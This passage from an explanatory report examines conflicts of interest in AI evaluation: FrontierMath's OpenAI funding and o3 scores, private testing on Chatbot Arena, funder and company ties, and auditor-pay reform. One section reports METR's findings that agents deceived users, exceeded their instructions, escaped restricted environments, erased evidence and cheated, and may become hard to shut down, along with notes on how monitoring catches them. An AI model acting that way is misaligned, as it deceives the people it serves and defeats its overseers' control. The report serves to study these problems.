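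Before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, Epoch asked for permission to name OpenAI but didn't get it in time, so its paper didn't mention the company. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Epoch updated its paper the same day with one sentence thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to solutions.

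More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules to keep the problems from leaking, and many did not know that an AI company was paying. If they had known, some might have refused the work or asked for more money, since people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit than from a rich company.

A contractor's complaint on an online forum in January 2025 drew wider attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, apologised and said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing who was paying. Epoch later explained that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but not which one. It had told some of them, but not systematically. Epoch therefore withheld more from its contributors than the contract required, though OpenAI was responsible for keeping its own name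 secret. Epoch has since promised to disclose industry funding and data access from the start.

### What OpenAI could have done with the answers

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the problems in training. A verbal promise is hard to enforce, and outsiders can't inspect a company's training data to see whether it kept the promise.

A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, and each would solve 25 percent of problems like these on average. On a test with 180 problems, their scores would differ by luck, and if they varied independently, the best would probably be about 31 percent. If the company chose that version and reported its score, it would overstate what the model can do. It could also try different training methods on small models and keep the methods that raised scores. This requires a test the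 company can run as often as it likes, which OpenAI had and its competitors didn't.

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That would rule out all of these uses, but it is the company's own account. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI had not yet answered a question about whether it used its access when training o3.

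The score is some evidence that the model had not memorised the answers. OpenAI ran the December test itself, so it must have had the answers to those problems, but a model that had memorised them should have solved far more than a quarter. There was also little time for memorisation, because Epoch released the benchmark only six weeks before OpenAI announced the result. Neither point rules out a smaller advantage, for example from using the problems to choose between versions of the model.

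Epoch's main safeguard was the holdout set, the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. If a model does much better on the other problems than on the holdout, the developer probably used the answers. Besiroglu said the holdout let Epoch check OpenAI's results, but Epoch was still finalising it when it published its clarification. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout. The public therefore heard the 25 percent figure before anyone could check it the way Epoch intended.

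Fifty problems are also too few to detect a small advantage. For a model that can solve a quarter of the problems in both groups, the difference between its scores on 250 ordinary problems and 50 holdout problems has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Epoch would need a gap of about 13 points to be fairly confident that luck wasn't the cause. The comparison would expose a model that had memorised the answers, but it could easily miss one that had gained five points. OpenAI also receives the holdout questions, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

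Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that OpenAI had structured its announcement of the result to make the company look closer to human-level AI than it was. Part of this criticism would hold even if OpenAI never misused its access. About a quarter of the problems were roughly at the level of a mathematics olympiad for school students, and OpenAI didn't say how o3's score broke down by difficulty. Readers who knew the benchmark for its hardest problems could easily have assumed that o3 was solving those.

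### The lower score for the released model

In April 2025, after OpenAI released o3, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10 percent. BusinessGhana reported that this matched a lower score OpenAI had published in December alongside a higher one. OpenAI's research chief had said at the launch that the higher score came from "aggressive" settings, which let the model use much more computing power on each question.

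Epoch suggested several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch's. The released model also appears to have been less powerful than the version OpenAI tested in December.

The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2 percent on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were also in Epoch's larger set, a model that still solved those 45 and failed every new problem would score nearly 16 percent. Luck could explain some of the remaining difference, but differences in the model or its settings probably mattered too.

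None of these explanations involves cheating, but the gap shows how much a developer can gain by running its own test. OpenAI could choose the most favourable settings and put that score first, and a reader might reasonably have taken 25 percent as the score of the product OpenAI would sell. Epoch corrected that impression, even though OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and commissioned a harder set of problems from Epoch. The contract gave Epoch the right to publish a disappointing score, and OpenAI evidently couldn't stop it from doing so.

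### Errors in the benchmark

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, the final figure rose to 42 percent. The table combines the corrections in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* with the top scores in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Tier 4 is the harder set that OpenAI commissioned later.

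| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the update | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems after the update | 295 | 43 |
| Top score in June 2026 | 87% | 88% |

Epoch AI says OpenAI paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026, but doesn't give the price. That audit presumably led to the corrections. OpenAI had a conflict of interest, because it owns the benchmark and could prefer corrections that help its own models. But scores rose for all the models, and their ranking stayed about the same. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has the top scores in the table.

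The errors could also help settle whether a model had memorised the answers. A model trained on the official solutions will tend to repeat their mistakes, which a model that solves the problems itself will seldom do. Researchers with access to o3's original answers could check how often it repeated these mistakes compared with models from other companies. The stable ranking is weak evidence against memorisation, since a model that had learned wrong answers should have fallen relative to the others when Epoch corrected them.

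FrontierMath went from very hard to nearly saturated in 19 months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had failed to solve only about 37 problems in Tiers 1–3 and five in Tier 4, excluding those Epoch has made public. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Anthropic's success shows that a company could reach the top without the access OpenAI had, but that access may still have been valuable in 2024, when scores were low and a big jump attracted a lot of attention.

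### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

A test's rules can also let a company improve its result. Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A user types in a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and chooses the better one. The site estimates each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the first should win a share *a*/(*a* + *b*) of their contests. The site converts these strengths into points, and on the usual scale a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time.

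Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and made public only the one they preferred. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for images. They found no private versions from academic labs.

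If a company tests several versions and publishes the best score, that score will tend to be too high, for the same reason as in the example of the 20 mathematics models. The disagreement is about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues say in one passage that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another they give about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says even this disappears as new votes come in.

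These estimates differ because they assume different spreads in the versions' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 versions will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while LMArena's 11 points from 50 tests requires only about 5. A standard deviation of 5 points could plausibly come from luck alone among equally good versions, but 65 would require real differences in how much voters like them.

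LMArena argues that real differences between versions aren't a problem, since a good test should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the winning version will be the one that best suits the Arena's voters, whose preferences may differ from those of other users. New votes would remove a lead that came from luck, but not one that came from suiting these voters. LMArena could help resolve the dispute by publishing the scores of the private versions, which Singh and colleagues didn't have.

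They also ran a small experiment on the site, submitting two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error. But this partly supports the critics, because a company that can publish the luckier of two scores gains several places without improving its model. Even LMArena's 11 points could move a model up two or three places where scores are this close.

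### Who gets the Arena's data

Companies also learn from the questions that users type in. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 percent. Companies that test more private versions get more data, and the site also shows some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of contests, compared with at most 3.3 percent for Reka, a small startup.

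To see how useful the data might be, they trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-Hard but didn't improve its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. LMArena points out that an AI model judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues had already argued that Arena-Hard's rankings closely match the Arena's. But that match may weaken once developers train for such questions, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can learn the Arena's style than of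 how much its ranking would rise.

Some of the factual dispute is about which models count as open. LMArena says open models received 40.9 percent of the contests, and accuses the critics of putting the share at 8.8 percent. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9 percent covers only fully open-source models. Their total including open-weight models is 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's.

The study also had a conflict of interest. Many of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after noticing that one of their models appeared less often than they expected. They disclose this. LMArena says that any provider could test private versions if there was capacity, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also says it shows larger companies' models more often because those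 models tend to be the best and users prefer them.

LMArena nevertheless promised to state that every provider can test several versions, and to mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, its score would be provisional until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought LMArena's first response had missed the main problem, that companies could hide their low scores. The provisional label helps with lucky scores, but it doesn't reveal the versions a company abandoned. In September 2025 LMArena said it had begun to log all changes to its ranking method.

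Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems built up gradually, partly through concessions to large providers. They don't claim that companies paid for this treatment. A leaderboard needs the most popular models to attract voters, so their developers have some leverage even if they pay nothing.

### What medicine has learned about sponsors

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, examines whether companies get better results when they pay for studies of their own drugs and devices. It combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. The table shows how often each outcome occurred in the sponsored studies relative to the others. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

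| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favourable on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | Not given |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is more relevant to AI safety, where the main question is how dangerous a product is, but it is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

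Sponsored studies did no worse than others on the usual checks of scientific quality, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that the standard checks couldn't explain the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as how it frames the question, which results it reports and how it presents the conclusions. For example, a company could run a trial perfectly but compare its drug with a weak alternative.

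AI has close parallels. A company reports selectively when it hides its weaker versions on a leaderboard, and it presents its results favourably when it puts its highest score first. An evaluator could check every answer correctly and still miss both practices.

Some of the medical difference may arise because companies have a reason to pay for large trials mainly when early results look promising. Their trials might then succeed more often even if nobody distorted anything. An experiment can separate the effect of selective funding from that of distortion, as researchers showed in India by changing how pollution auditors were paid.

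More recent evidence is consistent with Cochrane's. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry funding and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Both groups had industry funding, so this doesn't show how independent trials would compare.

But in animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, those without industry funding found larger benefits (*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*). Even so, the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies and 21 of 28 others. A sponsor's influence may therefore be easier to find in a study's conclusions than in its measurements.

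### Would AI evaluation show the same bias?

The medical results make sponsorship bias in AI evaluation more plausible, but the size of the effect may be very different. A drug company almost always wants its drug to look effective and safe, whereas the result an AI company wants depends on the test. A high score in mathematics helps sell the model, while a high score on helping novices make biological weapons could delay its release. A high score in hacking might do both. Researchers would have to decide which result each company wanted on each test before they could count favourable results.

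Funding is also easier to identify in medicine. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, most reports of clinical trials declare who paid, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. AI evaluations are harder to combine because they use different tasks, software and amounts of computing power. Anyone sorting AI papers by declared funding in November 2024 would have counted FrontierMath as independent of OpenAI. Mistakes like this would make a real bias look smaller.

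Repeating a clinical trial can take years, but an evaluator with the right problems can retest a public AI model in days, as Epoch did with o3. This should make AI evaluation more honest, because a company that exaggerates its score runs a real risk of being caught. The protection is much weaker for unreleased models, since the company decides who can test them.

### Unwelcome findings from evaluators who need access

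METR's work in 2026 suggests that dependence on companies does not reliably make evaluators timid. Its Frontier Risk Report relied on access from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and some companies privately reported cases in which their agents had misbehaved.

METR used this material to criticise how the companies' systems behave. It found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. In some cases, agents broke out of a restricted computing environment, lied to users or erased evidence. The companies' monitoring caught many cases, but its quality varied. METR also warned that agents operating without permission would become much harder to shut down in the coming months.

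Some findings were more reassuring. METR wasn't aware of agents taking extreme actions to gain long-term power outside artificial tests. It also found that the leading models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which makes them easier to monitor. A report with both kinds of finding is more credible than a one-sided one, although this doesn't prove that each conclusion was right.

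METR was also willing to criticise a single product. OpenAI approved its report on GPT-5.6 Sol despite the findings about cheating.

These reports are good evidence that evaluators who get access from companies sometimes still criticize them, but weaker evidence that access never affects what evaluators write. METR's summary of the risk report mostly describes the four companies together, so the criticism does less damage to each one. Companies may also tolerate some kinds of bad news, since a finding that an agent is dangerously capable is also evidence that it is capable. And the reports cover only companies that agreed to take part.

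Evaluators also have a reason to resist pressure. METR's reports are useful to companies and governments only if people trust them, and its donors support it largely because it is independent. An evaluator that hid a serious problem to keep its access could lose its reputation and funding if the problem came out. This incentive is weaker when only the evaluator and the company have seen the evidence, because others are less likely to discover the problem.

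### How to measure sponsorship bias directly

Neither the FrontierMath dispute nor *The Leaderboard Illusion* directly measures sponsorship bias in AI evaluation. The FrontierMath dispute is a single case, with no comparison group. *The Leaderboard Illusion* compares companies by their access and treatment, but doesn't examine who paid for the testing. The Cochrane review does compare studies by who funded them, but only studies of drugs and medical devices.

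A similar study of AI would need a lot of reports. Suppose half of independent evaluations favour the developer, and sponsorship has the same effect as in medicine, raising the share to about 64 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 200 independent reports and 200 sponsored ones. Few outside organisations test the most advanced models in depth, so collecting that many could take many years, and the methods would change in the meantime.

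Comparing reports on the same model by evaluators with different funders would be more practical. Independent readers could rate how worrying each conclusion was without knowing who had paid. A trusted outsider could also compare the drafts that evaluators send to companies with the published versions, which would let someone other than METR confirm its account of OpenAI's review.

The evaluators would have to use the same settings, or at least report them in full. Much of the difference between o3's headline scores, 25 percent from OpenAI and 10 percent from Epoch, may have come from OpenAI giving the model more computing power. Comparing only those scores would make the effect of letting a developer test its own model look huge.

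## What ties connect funders, evaluators and companies, and how are they managed?

Many of the people who fund AI evaluations, run them or build the models being tested have worked together, and a few are married to each other. Coefficient Giving asks its staff to disclose such ties internally and sometimes to recuse themselves. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees. Epoch AI takes money from AI companies but promises to disclose it and aims to keep control of what it publishes.

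### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with one other director for overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research it would fund, according to its *OpenAI general support* (2017). Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more work on alignment and on the policy problems AI might cause.

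Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with an organisation that was advancing AI. It thought that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only worked on reducing the risks.

Open Philanthropy and OpenAI already had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed this when it announced the grant. It also said it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates for a partnership based largely on its technical advisers' views. It didn't name those advisers, so readers couldn't tell how much OpenAI's own staff had influenced the grant.

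Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money mattered little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted the approval of a funder that took AI risk seriously instead. Open Philanthropy saw OpenAI's other income as an advantage, because it was often reluctant to provide too much of any organisation's budget. But a donor whose money isn't essential has less leverage if it later disapproves of what the recipient is doing.

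Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Open Philanthropy had planned to review informally each year whether the partnership was changing what OpenAI did. A participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* pointed out that it is hard to tell what difference any single director makes. Karnofsky later described the seat as a way to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world.

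### Shares in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, where Daniela is president. She and Karnofsky are now married, and Fortune reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired him to work on AI safety. That same month, Open Philanthropy opened its call for better capability evaluations. The call's list of dangerous capabilities drew on his priorities, so his ideas influenced what evaluators would test for, and he now works for a company whose models they test. The list doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, since its competitors' models would face the same tests.

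Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Open Philanthropy's main donors. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Tuna told Forbes India that the couple had moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 to direct any large return to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The stake was worth an estimated $500 million by mid-November 2025. Neither the couple nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI.

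Forbes later estimated the stake at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported for Anthropic's stock market debut, 0.8 percent would be worth $12 billion, though the real stake may be much smaller. Moskovitz has said that the couple's foundation holds all the shares and that he doesn't benefit from them personally. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient.

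Moving the shares addresses the concern about personal profit, but the foundation still has an interest in Anthropic's success because it can give away more if the shares rise. At the upper estimate of the stake's value, a 10 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the foundation $1.2 billion, roughly what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. An evaluator with a Coefficient grant could in principle cause such a fall by publishing a damaging finding.

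In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and that METR's safety reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. His post had nearly 5 million views when Protos reported on it. Protos did not check whether the claims were true.

The weakest part of his claim is the link to METR. METR doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient among its supporters, and it has published unflattering findings about Anthropic's security. But its public list of donors is incomplete, so some of its money could still come from the couple.

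Jaan Tallinn, another early investor in Anthropic, has a clearer link to METR. METR names the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes his money, among its supporters. Tallinn has described his policy on an online forum as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". A critic replied that an investment can look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to criticise the company later.

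### Who helped with the 2023 benchmark call

When Ajeya Cotra planned Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks, her husband, Paul Christiano, was still running METR's parent organisation. She therefore ruled that METR, then called ARC Evals, couldn't apply. Open Philanthropy disclosed the marriage in a footnote to the call. METR became a separate nonprofit and took its present name in December 2023, a month after the call opened.

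This kept METR from competing for the money but not from influencing the call. Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, were among 13 outsiders whom Open Philanthropy thanked for comments on a draft, and the call pointed applicants to METR's methods.

Two of the other commenters, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford, later received grants through the call. They had seen the criteria before other applicants did and had a chance to change them. The overlap has an innocent explanation, since the people who can improve a call for benchmarks are often those who can build good ones.

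Anthropic's leadership was less involved. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, was among those who answered Cotra's survey about the call. His answers aren't public.

Cotra now works at METR. She co-led its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. She no longer decides who gets the funder's money, so her marriage no longer creates a conflict there. But she has a new tie through METR, since one of the companies she assessed employs Karnofsky, her former colleague at Open Philanthropy.

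Avoiding one conflict of interest may also have made other groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Oliver Habryka argued on an online forum that METR and its former parent had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of such conflicts and had taken a very large share of what other donors gave, leaving less for organisations without those conflicts. Habryka wasn't a neutral observer, because his own organisation could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. Another participant listed METR among Open Philanthropy's grantees, and neither gave figures.

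### Coefficient Giving's rules

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates or recommends grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could affect their judgement, and to update it at least once a year. The list must include relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors if they overlap with the person's area of grantmaking.

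Coefficient's legal team then recommends how to handle each conflict. The mildest step is to tell the people who approve the grant about it. For a more serious conflict, Coefficient may bring in an independent reviewer or ask the investigator to withdraw completely.

The choice depends partly on whether someone suitable can step in, so the protection is weakest where the funder has the fewest experts. When Cotra took over technical safety grants in late 2023, few of her colleagues could have judged an application from ARC Evals in her place. Excluding the organization altogether was simpler, and outsiders could verify it more easily.

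Coefficient also bans staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list or trading on confidential information. Staff need approval before accepting any outside payment. Coefficient generally discourages them from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests they attend as observers instead. In 2017, by contrast, a board seat was the main reason for its largest AI grant.

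These rules apply to team members but don't clearly cover the donors, whose Anthropic shares are worth far more than any investment a typical grantmaker is likely to have.

Outsiders see little of what staff disclose. Open Philanthropy once published relationships alongside its grants, but it generally stopped in August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that some of them seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. Open Philanthropy kept a few, such as those already discussed in public.

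### METR's and Epoch AI's rules

METR's rule on donations used to be looser. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that limit, people with shares in the companies METR tests could still have become its largest group of donors.

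METR now refuses these donations entirely. Its *Why donate?* says the ban includes gifts made at an employee's direction, so an employee can't avoid it by asking a charitable fund to send the money. The ban could cost METR a lot, given how much Anthropic's employees have pledged to charity.

The published ban covers employees of AI companies but not investors or former employees. It therefore rules out a small gift from a junior engineer at Anthropic but allows money from Tallinn, who may have much more at stake in the company.

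When METR can't remove a conflict of interest, it promises to disclose the conflict in the assessment concerned. This is more useful than a general list of interests because readers see the warning next to the finding it affects.

Epoch AI does not ban company money. When considering a project, it looks at editorial independence, whether the results will be public, whether the project would deepen its own understanding, and whether the client makes important decisions about AI and so can put good research to use. These criteria make the developers of the most advanced models attractive clients, but those developers also have the most to gain from a favourable report.

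Since the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch has promised to disclose industry sponsorship and data access. It also says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies. That removes one way a client could benefit from hiring it, though an estimate of how many developers a proposed law would affect can still influence policy.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. It expects them to gain value when its work matters most, presumably because AI is then advancing quickly. The shares also give Epoch a small reason to welcome good news about companies it studies. If it held $5 million of them, a 10 percent fall would cost it $500,000, or about 2 percent of what it receives from Coefficient in a year. Apollo Research has a stricter rule on financial interests, but it applies to individual staff.

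| Organisation | What it forbids | What it discloses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Trading in restricted companies or on confidential information; outside payments without approval | Staff relationships, internally | Public disclosure of most ties; the donors' own investments |
| METR | Money from AI companies; donations by their employees or at their direction | Names of many donors; remaining conflicts, in the affected assessment | Free tokens; gifts from investors and former employees; the size of each donation |
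| Epoch AI | No ban on company money | Industry sponsorship and data access; most larger donations, with amounts | The prices of contracts; which AI shares it owns, and how many |

METR, Epoch and Coefficient each rely on a different protection. METR's ban is the easiest for an outsider to understand, but it works only for an evaluator that can raise enough money elsewhere. Epoch publishes more about its donors than METR does, though it depends far more on a single donor. Coefficient has the most detailed procedure for personal relationships, but outsiders can see less of how it works in practice than they can with the other two.

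### Does friendship matter more than money?

A critic of Open Philanthropy was troubled by friendships between its senior people and Anthropic's, citing the economist Bryan Caplan's view that friendships are often a bigger conflict of interest than money. Moskovitz could move his shares to a foundation, but that would not remove a conflict that comes from friendship. Bias from friendship may also be harder to notice, because a grantmaker who trusts a friend's judgement may simply think the friend is right, while one who owns shares in a company knows that the share price affects them.

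An Anthropic employee described something similar in another online discussion. They said they were probably biased by many things, including their social environment, a secure high-status job and a wish not to hurt people's feelings, but thought the value of their shares accounted for only a tiny fraction of the bias. People are poor judges of their own biases, so this is weak evidence about the size of each effect. If the employee is right, though, the common proposal to pay safety staff in cash instead of shares would leave most of the bias in place.

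The critics' broader concern is a shared outlook. One critic argued that Open Philanthropy supported evaluations and companies' voluntary safety policies largely because it was too inclined to trust the companies. In its 2025 call, the funder justified better tests partly by citing promises companies had made, which fits this account. But it also fits the simpler explanation that staff thought the tests would be useful whatever the companies did. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how the funder treated equally good proposals that assumed the companies couldn't be trusted.

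Some of the overlap in outlook is visible in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Karnofsky co-founded two of its best-known organisations, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's main AI laboratory combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Three of the Anthropic registrants were recruiters, however, and the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement. Transformer, which reports on these ties, disclosed in the same article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

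Open Philanthropy says that if it ruled out every grant involving a personal connection, it would lose "some of our best chances at impact". It hires people with deep experience in their fields, who usually know the other experts.

Evaluation groups are also connected through their staff and joint projects. Ryan Greenblatt, who commented on the draft of the 2023 call, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote Epoch's study of the market for training environments, both now appear on METR's list of technical staff. Epoch also helped METR build a software engineering benchmark in 2025. A funder that wanted a reviewer with no connection to any of these groups would have to look outside the field, and might get someone who couldn't tell a good test from a bad one.

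This is a good argument for allowing ties, but not for keeping them private. It has also weakened as the field has grown. Coefficient's AI safety team is much larger than it was in 2023, so it should be easier to find a qualified reviewer who isn't a friend of the applicant. It may be no easier to find one who disagrees with the funder's general view of AI, because people who disagree are less likely to apply to work there.

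### What disclosure can fix

Disclosure is most useful when readers can act on it. If they know that OpenAI paid for a benchmark and has the answers, they can wait for an independent test before believing OpenAI's score. A marriage between two people involved in a decision is harder to act on, because readers can look more closely at the decision but can't calculate how much the marriage changed it.

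In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was unusually frank about its dependence on strong working relationships with companies. It said this dependence affected the project's design and its own judgement during the work. It was fairly reluctant to object when companies wanted to remove details, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them, and sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions.

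The companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its confidential information, and each company received a private report on itself from METR before that point. A company could therefore have read an unfavourable assessment and withdrawn without the public ever knowing it had taken part. A reader who commented on the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

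METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour helps readers interpret them. For example, readers can tell that the lack of comparisons doesn't mean the four companies are equally safe. But they still can't see the details that companies removed, so they can't check METR's judgment that those details were unimportant.

Coefficient could learn more from its internal disclosures without publishing anyone's personal details. It could ask an outside researcher to compare grants that involved a personal tie with similar ones that didn't, and have independent experts rate the results without knowing which grants involved a tie. If the connected grants turned out worse, staff had probably been too generous to people they knew, while better results would support Coefficient's claim that its connections help it find good work. The comparison would miss any bias that all the staff share, because it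 would affect both groups of grants.

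## Would another way of paying evaluators make them more independent?

Paying evaluators differently would probably make them more independent, but only if companies also lost the power to choose who tests them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed how pollution auditors got their work and pay. The auditors' reports became far more accurate, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution.

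### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each factory chose an audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the factory's wastewater and boiler fumes, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

The system had rules against abuse. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and it could lose that certification for filing inaccurate reports. But factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

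Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. They took 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly chose about half for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit.
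- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 percent of it.

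| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

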